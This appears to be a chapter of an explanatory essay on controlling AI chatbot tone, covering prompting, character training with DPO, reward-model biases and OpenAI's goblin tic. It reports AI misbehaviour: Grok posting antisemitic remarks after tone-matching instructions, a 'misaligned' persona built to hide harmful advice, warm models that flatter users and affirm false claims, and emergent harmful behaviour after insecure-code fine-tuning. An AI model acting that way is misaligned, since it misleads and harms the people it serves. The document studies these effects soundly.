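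In a survey of other researchers' work, Zaib and Alhazmi found that this kind of trouble is common. Prompts can usually set one aspect of style, such as formality, but when a prompt asks for a certain formality, mood and persona together, the output often favours one at the expense of another. They add that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the results, which makes tests hard to reproduce. The survey doesn't measure how often style instructions fail when a developer rewords or combines them.

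ChatGPT's menus offer seven base styles and three positions for each of four controls, which makes 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations before the user writes any custom instructions. Some of these settings conflict. The Efficient style should avoid extra words, but the setting for more enthusiasm is meant to add excitement and curiosity, which take words to express. OpenAI says the controls work "alongside" the chosen personality but does not say which takes precedence. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* reports that the settings took effect at once and did what OpenAI promised, but its writer spent a weekend mixing them and could have tried only a small share of the combinations.

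A developer can avoid some conflicts between instructions by stating which one takes priority. For example, "Be warm and brief" leaves unclear when warmth justifies another sentence, so the developer could instead write "Use at most two sentences, and be as warm as that allows." This puts the length limit first, and anyone can check it by counting. To test whether the wording matters, the developer can write the instruction in several equivalent ways, run the same customer questions under each, and compare the results.

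### The em dash

By 2025, many readers took em dashes as a sign of AI-written text, and users complained that ChatGPT kept using them after being told to stop. This instruction should be easier to follow than one about tone, since it involves one character and no judgement about tone. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the instruction now worked if users put it in their custom instructions, which he called a small win.

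Altman gave no figures, and he claimed only that ChatGPT would follow the instruction, not that its default had changed. OpenAI's sample answers contain em dashes in six of the seven styles, all except Efficient. The December controls don't cover punctuation, so users who don't want em dashes still have to write the instruction. This fits the policy OpenAI's staff described on its podcast, which is to let users switch a quirk off rather than train it out of the model for everyone.

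Testing Altman's claim would take little more than a program that counts dashes. The test would need to cover a range of tasks, because a model that leaves dashes out of a chatty reply might still use them in an essay or keep them when editing text that already has them.

Someone running an open model can prevent em dashes more reliably by having the software set the probability of every token that contains one to zero before it picks the next token. The dash can then never appear. Zaib and Alhazmi class this as control at the decoding stage, and note that it suits particular words and lengths but offers little control over tone. The model could replace each dash with a comma or a semicolon and leave the sentences otherwise unchanged.

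### Grok in July 2025

A few lines about tone did far more damage at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X that replies publicly when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, the account began posting antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised on 12 July and published an explanation. It blamed an update to the software that feeds text to the bot, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. For 16 hours, the update had put old instructions back into use. xAI ran line-removal tests, in which a developer takes lines out of the instructions and checks how the replies change, and identified three lines as responsible:

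- One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are "politically correct".
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and to reflect them in its reply.
- The third told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging, and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post also made it follow earlier posts in the same thread, including hateful ones, instead of answering responsibly or declining.

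None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any political view. Individually, they resemble ordinary requests for a lively style, and the second would be sensible in many settings. For example, a customer who writes to an insurer in simple, informal English may well prefer a reply in the same style. But an instruction to match the user's tone lets the user set the tone, and on X that user could be someone trying to provoke an outrageous reply. To check such a line, developers would have to test it on hostile threads as well as friendly ones.

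xAI was investigating its own failure, and it published neither the test results nor the share of bad replies that each line explained. Its statement that the model was not to blame also needs care. The instructions may have been the only thing that changed that day, but another model given the same three lines might have stayed within bounds, because a model's training affects how far it will go to follow an instruction about style. xAI said it had removed the old code and would publish the bot's new system prompt.

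## Training a manner into the model

A developer who wants a model to keep a tone without instructions in every system prompt has to train the model to use that tone, and usually starts with a written description of it.

### Describing the behaviour in writing

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the version dated 27 October 2025 gives detailed rules on style (OpenAI, 2025). By default, the model should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, use formatting sparingly, and avoid hyperbole and clichés. Such rules leave a lot to judgement, so OpenAI added short sample conversations with good and bad replies. When a user writes "Hello", the good reply is "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and the bad one is "Yo! What's up?" with a grinning emoji. When the user writes "yooooooooo", the casual reply is the good one and the formal reply is the bad one.

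Some samples show that a model can have too much of a trait as well as too little. In one, a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key over an open network. OpenAI rejects both a correct but dry explanation and one in which numbers "whirl around" in a "mathematical dance". In the reply it approves, the model calls the method elegant and otherwise just explains it. A reward that always increased with enthusiasm would therefore train the wrong style.

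OpenAI also decided how easily each trait should change. The context of a conversation could make the model less professional or less warm, but only an explicit instruction could make it less curious or less optimistic.

OpenAI has said less about how it trains models to follow these rules. It wrote in the first draft, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), that it planned to use the document to guide researchers and data labellers, who produce the examples and comparisons for reinforcement learning. It was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the text. With the rule about greetings, for instance, a labeller could prefer the formal reply after "Hello" and the casual one after "yooooooooo". A reward model trained on many such comparisons could learn that the right tone depends on the user's.

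By March 2026, OpenAI described the Spec as a document mainly for people. It said it deliberately left out training recipes because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It included sample replies as examples of style, since tone can be "difficult to convey in prose".

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, reports that the company's 29 October 2026 revision of its rules "retires most detailed style guidance" and organises the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI had argued in March that explicit rules partly make up for limits in a model's intelligence, and that this was becoming less necessary. But it was still adjusting tone by other means. On the same day, it updated GPT-6 for ChatGPT users on the free and cheaper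 Go plans to make replies more concise and less flattering. With fewer written rules, outsiders have less to compare such changes with.

Detailed rules had not been enough to produce the intended style. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already called for succinct replies and judicious formatting, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record later updates to fix both length and style. In March 2026, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and in May, one to GPT-5.5 Instant reduced "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully match the Spec. The document describes behaviour up to about three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may produce the right replies in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting.

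Anthropic calls its written principles for Claude a constitution. In its Constitutional AI method, a model uses these principles to criticise and compare responses, which can replace some of the work of human labellers. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 constitution was mostly about content and consisted of instructions for comparing two responses, in the form "Choose the response which is more...". Anthropic later used the approach to train character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but did not publish the full details.

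### From a constitution to training data

Maiya and colleagues, including Lambert and a researcher at Anthropic, developed their own version of character training and released the code, data and finished models. The sarcastic and poetic refusals to help someone buy steroids came from these models. The team started with three small open models that already worked as chatbots: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

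Each model had 11 versions, each trained on a different persona. Some personas mainly affected style, such as sarcastic, poetic and remorseful (which constantly apologises). Others involved values. The "loving" persona is gentle and supportive, "flourishing" tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and "misaligned" hides harmful suggestions in advice that looks helpful.

For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They then put the constitution in the system prompt of a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which acted as the teacher, and instructed it to express the traits without mentioning them. GLM reasons before it answers, so the researchers also wrote the opening of its reasoning, a sentence about wanting the response to match its traits.

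The teacher answered questions from an existing general collection, along with new ones meant to bring out particular statements in the constitution. The researchers wrote several new questions for each statement and had another model produce more. The student, the small model they were training, answered the same questions with no instructions about its persona. The researchers then paired the two models' answers to each question, marking the teacher's as preferred and the student's as rejected.

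If an insurer used this method, its constitution might include "I answer in two formal sentences." The teacher's two-sentence answer to "Is my bicycle covered?" would be the preferred response, and the student's usual chatty paragraph the rejected one. The training data leaves out the teacher's system prompt and reasoning, so the student learns to write this way without being told to.

The method only works if a system prompt can already produce the right manner in the teacher. It copies the prompt's effect on a large model into a small one. It may copy more than the developer intended, because the two answers in each pair also differ in length, layout and word choice, and the data doesn't mark which differences matter.

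### Direct preference optimisation

The student learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning from comparisons first trains a reward model and then uses its scores. DPO skips that step and adjusts the student directly, treating the change in an answer's probability since the start of training as its score. For a question x with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the quantity to reduce, known as the loss, is

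L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) ] ).

Here π(A|x) is the probability the student now gives to answer A, and π₀(A|x) is the probability it gave before training. The function σ is the logistic function also used in a reward model, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive number that sets how much a change in probability counts.

Before training, the probabilities haven't changed, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose after some training the logarithm is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as before training, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives a margin of 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The loss falls to −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55.

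Further training widens the gap between the two answers, but its effect weakens as the gap grows. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would require a difference of about 22.5 between the logarithms, compared with 3 in the example.

The formula depends only on that difference. Logarithms of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.55, even though the preferred answer would have become less likely than before training. The lost probability would go to other answers, possibly in a style nobody chose. The researchers added a second term, with a weight of 0.1, that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer. They also added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's token probabilities.

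### Training on the model's own writing

In the next stage, which the paper calls introspection, the student writes training material about its own character. The researchers put the constitution in its system prompt and gave it ten writing tasks, including a diary entry, a letter to an earlier version of itself and a Wikipedia-style biography. They collected 1,000 responses to each. In one biography, the "nonchalant" Llama claimed that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

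The researchers also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of the student. Half had no set topic, and the rest invited the copies to reflect on themselves. In one conversation, two sarcastic copies discussed watching paint dry in great detail. Shorter conversations often lacked this kind of invention, and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to understand.

Supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 transcripts then taught the student to reproduce them, so that it would learn details of the persona that the constitution left out. In one example, the humorous Llama was asked for a haiku. It wrote about snow and moonlight before any training, and still wrote about snow after DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, it compared its thoughts to popcorn.

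This stage makes the result harder to predict. A developer can check ten statements in an afternoon, but the transcripts for one persona run to about 8 million tokens, and few developers would read them all. The student could introduce a verbal habit in the transcripts and then learn it when trained on them.

### Changes in the models' preferred traits

To measure what the training had changed, Maiya and colleagues used the trait ratings described earlier, which come from a model's choices between two traits. They drew the pairs from a list of about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and used questions from real chatbot users. Each trait would come up roughly 330 times in the 25,000 responses. The ratings use the chess system Elo, in which a trait gains more points for beating a highly rated trait than a low-rated one.

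The original models had different preferences. Qwen favoured methodical and formal traits, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma leaned towards excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious traits. The researchers compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after each had trained on the loving constitution.

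This is good evidence that training can override a model's earlier preferences, at least for one persona. But all three students learned from the same teacher, GLM, which was also the judge. They may have become more alike partly because they were copying GLM's version of a loving assistant, and another teacher might have produced a different version. Repeating the experiment with several teachers would show how much of the result comes from the constitution.

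The ratings also fell for traits opposed to the persona, such as arrogance in the loving models, although the constitutions focused on desired behaviour. The paper takes this as a sign that the models learned "the spirit of the constitution". A simpler explanation is that a teacher playing a loving assistant rarely sounds arrogant, so training on its answers discourages arrogance without any statement against it.

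### Holding the persona under pressure

The researchers tried to make the models drop their personas, because a persona that disappears when a user objects to it would be of limited use. They took 500 new questions and added one of eight instructions to each, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They then tested whether a classifier could identify the persona from the response.

Models given a persona only by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering, which changes a model's activations directly, worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Character training did best on average.

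Some of the eight instructions were ordinary requests, though, including "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style." A model that stayed sarcastic after that would score well on this test despite ignoring the user's request, which is behavior OpenAI's approach to tone is meant to avoid. The insurer might want its chatbot to stay polite with a customer who is trying to provoke it, but still switch to simpler English when someone asks. The experiment measured only how well the trained models kept their personas, so it can't show whether they could still change their style on request.

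Another test avoided this problem. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the second reply. The conversation therefore contained an example of the wrong style but no instruction to follow it. The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply. They use the F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier finds every response from each persona and never mislabels one. The other rows come from a separate comparison and show how often a judge found the fully trained model more coherent than an alternative.

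| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The second stage clearly helped the models stay in character. It's less clear that writing about themselves caused the improvement, because the models also trained for longer. Maiya and colleagues say they would need to vary the amount, diversity and source of the transcripts to find out. It would also be useful to train a model for the same extra amount on more of the teacher's answers instead.

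### Coherence and general ability

In the coherence comparison, the judge chose which of two responses was more coherent, given the intended persona. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses, which removes model judges' known tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second. But GLM was both teacher and judge, so it may still have rated responses that resemble its own as more coherent.

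Gemma's character-trained versions beat its prompted ones 56.5 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the true figure could easily be 50 per cent. The researchers noticed that, when prompted, Gemma played the personas more realistically than Llama and Qwen did, with less exaggeration. If that explains the result, training adds less when a model already handles a persona prompt well. Many current models follow prompts much better than these three, so developers who train them may not see the large gains found for Llama and Qwen.

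The paper also concludes that character training leaves general ability intact except where the persona is meant to reduce it. The researchers ran the loving, flourishing and misaligned versions of each model on five standard tests. The misaligned Llama fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This drop is unsurprising because its constitution required plausible but misleading information.

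The results for the other two personas are less reassuring than the conclusion. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 per cent with the loving one. Each drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But with the loving persona, Llama's score barely changed and Gemma's rose by almost 3 points, so the results don't show that kinder models are less truthful in general. Qwen also gained more than 10 points with each persona on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

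An insurer that had trained Qwen to be kinder would therefore need to recheck its factual accuracy as well as its tone. The researchers did not run these tests on any of the mainly stylistic personas, such as sarcastic or poetic.

### How fine the control is

Maiya and colleagues claim that character training gives "fine-grained control over persona". Their main evidence is a comparison of models trained on two broadly similar constitutions, flourishing and loving. Both groups became less arrogant, but the flourishing models moved further towards ethical traits and away from sycophancy, while the loving models became gentler and more contemplative. These measured differences match what the wording of each constitution would suggest.

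That falls short of specifying a precise change in tone. The researchers revised the constitutions after testing early models, and they recommend using the trait ratings to guide further rewording. A developer can get close to an intended persona by writing a constitution, training a model, measuring the result and trying again. But this doesn't show that the developer could have predicted the result from the first draft, which is what foreseeability requires. The researchers could have tested this by recording which traits they expected to change before altering one statement in a constitution.

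Most of the personas are also much stronger than a business would want. Asked which five historical figures it would invite to dinner, the original Llama named five and gave a reason for each. The remorseful version apologised for three paragraphs and named five people without individual reasons. A classifier should have little trouble telling such a response from a sarcastic or poetic one. An insurer is more likely to want replies that are slightly warmer than last month's and just as complete, and sorting responses into 11 vivid personas is little evidence of whether training can make such a small change. The remorseful answer also shows that a strong change of manner can remove useful content, though the paper presents its method as changing manner more than content.

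Human raters could settle some of these doubts, and the researchers suggest using them along with other model judges. The researchers trained only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. The first comparison to make on a larger model would be between the trained version and one given a carefully written system prompt, since the result for Gemma suggests that a good prompt may sometimes work nearly as well.

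## How a rewarded style spreads beyond its intended setting

A developer may want a style in only one setting, such as a playful preset that users can choose. But the model uses the same parameters in every setting, so training it for the preset can change its style elsewhere. The training can also change the substance of answers, for example by adding factual mistakes.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's replies for lexical tics, words or phrases that a model uses far more often than the context warrants. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially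 alarming at the time.

The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to users of the Nerdy preset. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78.

On average, then, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response in any other style.

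The preset's system prompt partly explains this, since it told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But the parts that OpenAI published don't mention goblins, and the word had become more common from one model to the next, so the company suspected its training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without. That figure doesn't measure how strong the preference was, but even a small preference can matter because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

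### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. During training, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared with and without that prompt, and their frequency increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

One simple explanation is that training raised the score of "goblin" by the same amount with and without the Nerdy preset. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies the probability of a rare token by about 2.7. If "goblin" had a 1 in 1,000 chance at some point in a Nerdy response and a 1 in 78,000 chance elsewhere, those chances would rise to about 1 in 370 and 1 in 29,000. The word would still be rare outside the preset, but ChatGPT writes so many responses that people would notice. This explanation fits the pattern OpenAI saw, though the company has not shown that this happened inside the model.

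OpenAI also described a loop that could strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours playful responses, and some of these mention goblins.
2. The model therefore writes more responses that mention goblins.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns from those examples to mention goblins more readily.

OpenAI measured the reward's preference and the parallel rise during training, and it found many "goblin" and "gremlin" examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the rise outside the preset and that reused responses then reinforced it. The inference is plausible, but the most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare the ordinary responses, and OpenAI's post doesn't describe such a test. Some of the examples in the fine-tuning data could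 also have come from other sources.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words, which by then included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Staff noticed this while testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress mentions of the creatures. It later published a command for users who wanted them back.

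Removing the preset was therefore not enough to remove the style from later models. If an insurer trained one model to be playful on a road-safety page for children and formal in its claims chatbot, it would need to check the claims chatbot for jokes.

### Why reward models favour some styles

OpenAI has not explained why its Nerdy reward favoured goblins, but researchers have measured similar preferences in public reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They paired each exaggerated answer with a plainer version and asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature. They then gave the pairs to four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges.

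The models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The commercial judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases, while people chose it in about 50 per cent.

On lists, the reward models disagreed with people only around 15 per cent of the time, because people mostly liked them too. A reward model that matched these people's preferences perfectly would still encourage bullet points, so a developer who wants plain paragraphs can't get them just by making the reward model more accurate.

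Some of the four reward models' preferences probably come from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from that data. When only one of two responses used a list, people had picked it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated response always lost reduced the models' overall disagreement with people only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

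Attempts to correct a bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models three answers per school maths problem. One answer was wrong and two were correct, with one correct answer averaging 171 words and the other padded to about 477. A reward model with no length bias would rank each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised padding and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

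The reward models also penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking those answers by an average of 22.6 per cent. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases on length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from a reward model's activations. The same method did not work well on flattery, or on a preference for text that resembled the writing of particular language models.

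### When fixing one bias creates another

Several of the same researchers found that a successful correction to length can alter other behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long responses. If a reward model gave a response the score r, training used

r − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100),

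where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 4, for example, cutting 50 tokens is worth 2 points. The researchers trained the model four times at each of three strengths: 0, 4 and 8.

As they raised the penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became less reliable, as the chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

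Confidence probably rose because expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to score it poorly, so leaving it out makes answers shorter and increases their reward. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain. The model did as well as before on a multiple-choice test, which suggests that it still had the knowledge but used it less well in open-ended answers.

A developer who looked only at response length would have judged this training successful. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects. They recommend measuring the trained model's own responses and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of these the developer is trying to change. For instance, an insurer that rewards short replies should check that its chatbot still tells customers when it doesn't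 know whether a policy covers them.

### Warmth and accuracy

A developer who trains a model to be warm usually wants the same answers in a kinder tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether the answers stay the same. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

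The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, so some of these increases are large.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It averaged 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user also stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and asserts that he did. The original model answers no and explains how he died in Berlin. The warm model invites the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history together" and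 says that declassified documents support the idea.

The study's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions rather than these averages. The institute's press release reports this as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different quantity. An increase in the error rate from 20 to 30 per cent, for example, is a rise of 10 percentage points but means 50 per cent more mistakes.

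Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- *Lost ability.* The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and maths, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- *Shorter replies.* Warm replies averaged 734 characters against 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
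- *Fine-tuning itself.* The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Compared with the originals, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.
- *The training method.* Asking three models to be warm in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, but by less and less consistently.

The cold models are the strongest evidence that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the mistakes. But "cold" also meant direct and concise. That style may help accuracy, which could have hidden some damage from fine-tuning. A model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone would have been a better comparison.

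### A test without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran that comparison in October 2026 on three small models. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. On three of the tests that both studies used, the percentages of correct answers were:

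| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B, medical | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, general knowledge | 49 | 35 | 44 |
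| DeepSeek-R1 8B, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, medical | 68 | 58 | 59 |

The average of the nine scores falls from 66 per cent to 59 after fine-tuning on the original replies and to 60 after fine-tuning on the warm ones. In this experiment, fine-tuning itself lowered the scores, and the warmth of the replies made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions.

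The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models. Ibrahim and colleagues also suspected that small models lose ability more easily. The cold models in the earlier study were all larger, and fine-tuning alone did them little harm. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones may lose it mainly when trained to be warm. Training the larger models on the unaltered replies would test this.

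Shi and colleagues also found some evidence against the claim in their paper's title. In a second experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version had only warm replies, while the other varied the tone by subject, with direct replies for maths, professional ones for medicine, firm ones for users with mistaken opinions and warm ones for emotional support. Most scores changed little this time. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm versions of all three models scored lower than the originals, by 23, 9 and 13 points, and 7 to 29 points lower than the versions with a varied tone. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, and this experiment had no version trained without a chosen tone. Even so, it is too early to conclude that warmth is harmless.

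The varied tone raised the rate at which Llama resisted sycophancy from 3.7 to only 9.6 per cent, and it reduced Llama's score on a programming test from 43 to 32 per cent.

The team used reinforcement learning to train for empathy only once, on one small model. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. A reward that also scored correctness might have worked better.

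The side effects of warmth vary between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, a 2026 comparison of 13 open models, found that highly agreeable personas made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B noticeably more sycophantic, while GPT-OSS 20B changed much less.

Current models can be both warm and much less sycophantic when given careful instructions. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of four models, including GPT-6 Astra, under three system prompts. A strictly factual prompt told the model to hold its position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions, in a neutral tone. A second prompt kept those rules but asked the model to show proportionate warmth and acknowledge what the user had disclosed. The warm prompt cut Astra's sycophancy from a baseline of 27.4 per cent to 8.2 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 24.9 per cent.

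The factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, which roughly indicates how much the warmth was still adding. But with it, the models failed to validate users appropriately in 8 to 42 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent or less with the warm prompt. An insurer might accept slightly more sycophancy from a chatbot that responds decently to a customer whose house has burned down, provided it has checked that the chatbot still describes the policy correctly.

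### Training that is meant to spread

Spread can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried to produce it on purpose. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small number of them into ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, but without these conversations.

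The new model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and harmful advice. In a stricter test, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests unrelated to health. They had hoped the effects of the training would spread, but they wrote that this finding was "initially surprising to us", so they had not foreseen how far the effects would reach.

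The traits also persisted when prompts pushed the model towards harm, and the model did not become harder to instruct in general. Prompts designed to produce bad medical advice had less effect on the new model, while prompts for helpful health answers worked about equally well on both.

This experiment concerns values much more than tone. A model can be honest in two curt sentences or five friendly paragraphs, and the published results don't cover warmth, length, formatting or favourite words. They support the idea that training in one setting can change behaviour in many others, but they don't show that a developer could spread a chosen tone in the same way, or stop an unwanted phrase from spreading with it.

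### Confining what a model learns

Developers can limit this spread by asking for the unwanted trait during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on clear, formal letters that overuse "heretofore". It could add "You love old legal words" to the system prompt during training, then remove the line before release.

It probably works because the instruction already makes the word likely, so the model has less to learn. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each example token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of "heretofore" from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the model's ordinary style should change less.

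Models trained to write insecure code can start behaving harmfully on unrelated subjects, which is more serious than the spread of legal vocabulary. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that when the training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the trained model did not show this wider harmful behavior under an ordinary system prompt or with no system prompt.

The model had still learned the behaviour. The prompt "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code", brought it back to some degree. A style confined in this way might also return when a user's request resembles the training instruction. For example, the insurer's chatbot could avoid "heretofore" in ordinary replies but use it whenever a customer asks about a legal term.

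OpenAI's Nerdy training was similar in that the reward applied only under a prompt that asked for a playful style, yet the goblin metaphors spread beyond that prompt. This may be because the prompt asked for playfulness in general, so the creature words were still something new for the model to learn. A prompt that asked for goblin metaphors might have confined them better, but OpenAI would have had to know about them before training to write one.

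## Adjusting tone through the model's internal activations

A developer can look at the model's activations to find out which trait to inoculate against, since they may show how a dataset will shift the model's tone. The developer can also adjust the activations to change the tone directly, without rewriting the prompt or retraining the model.

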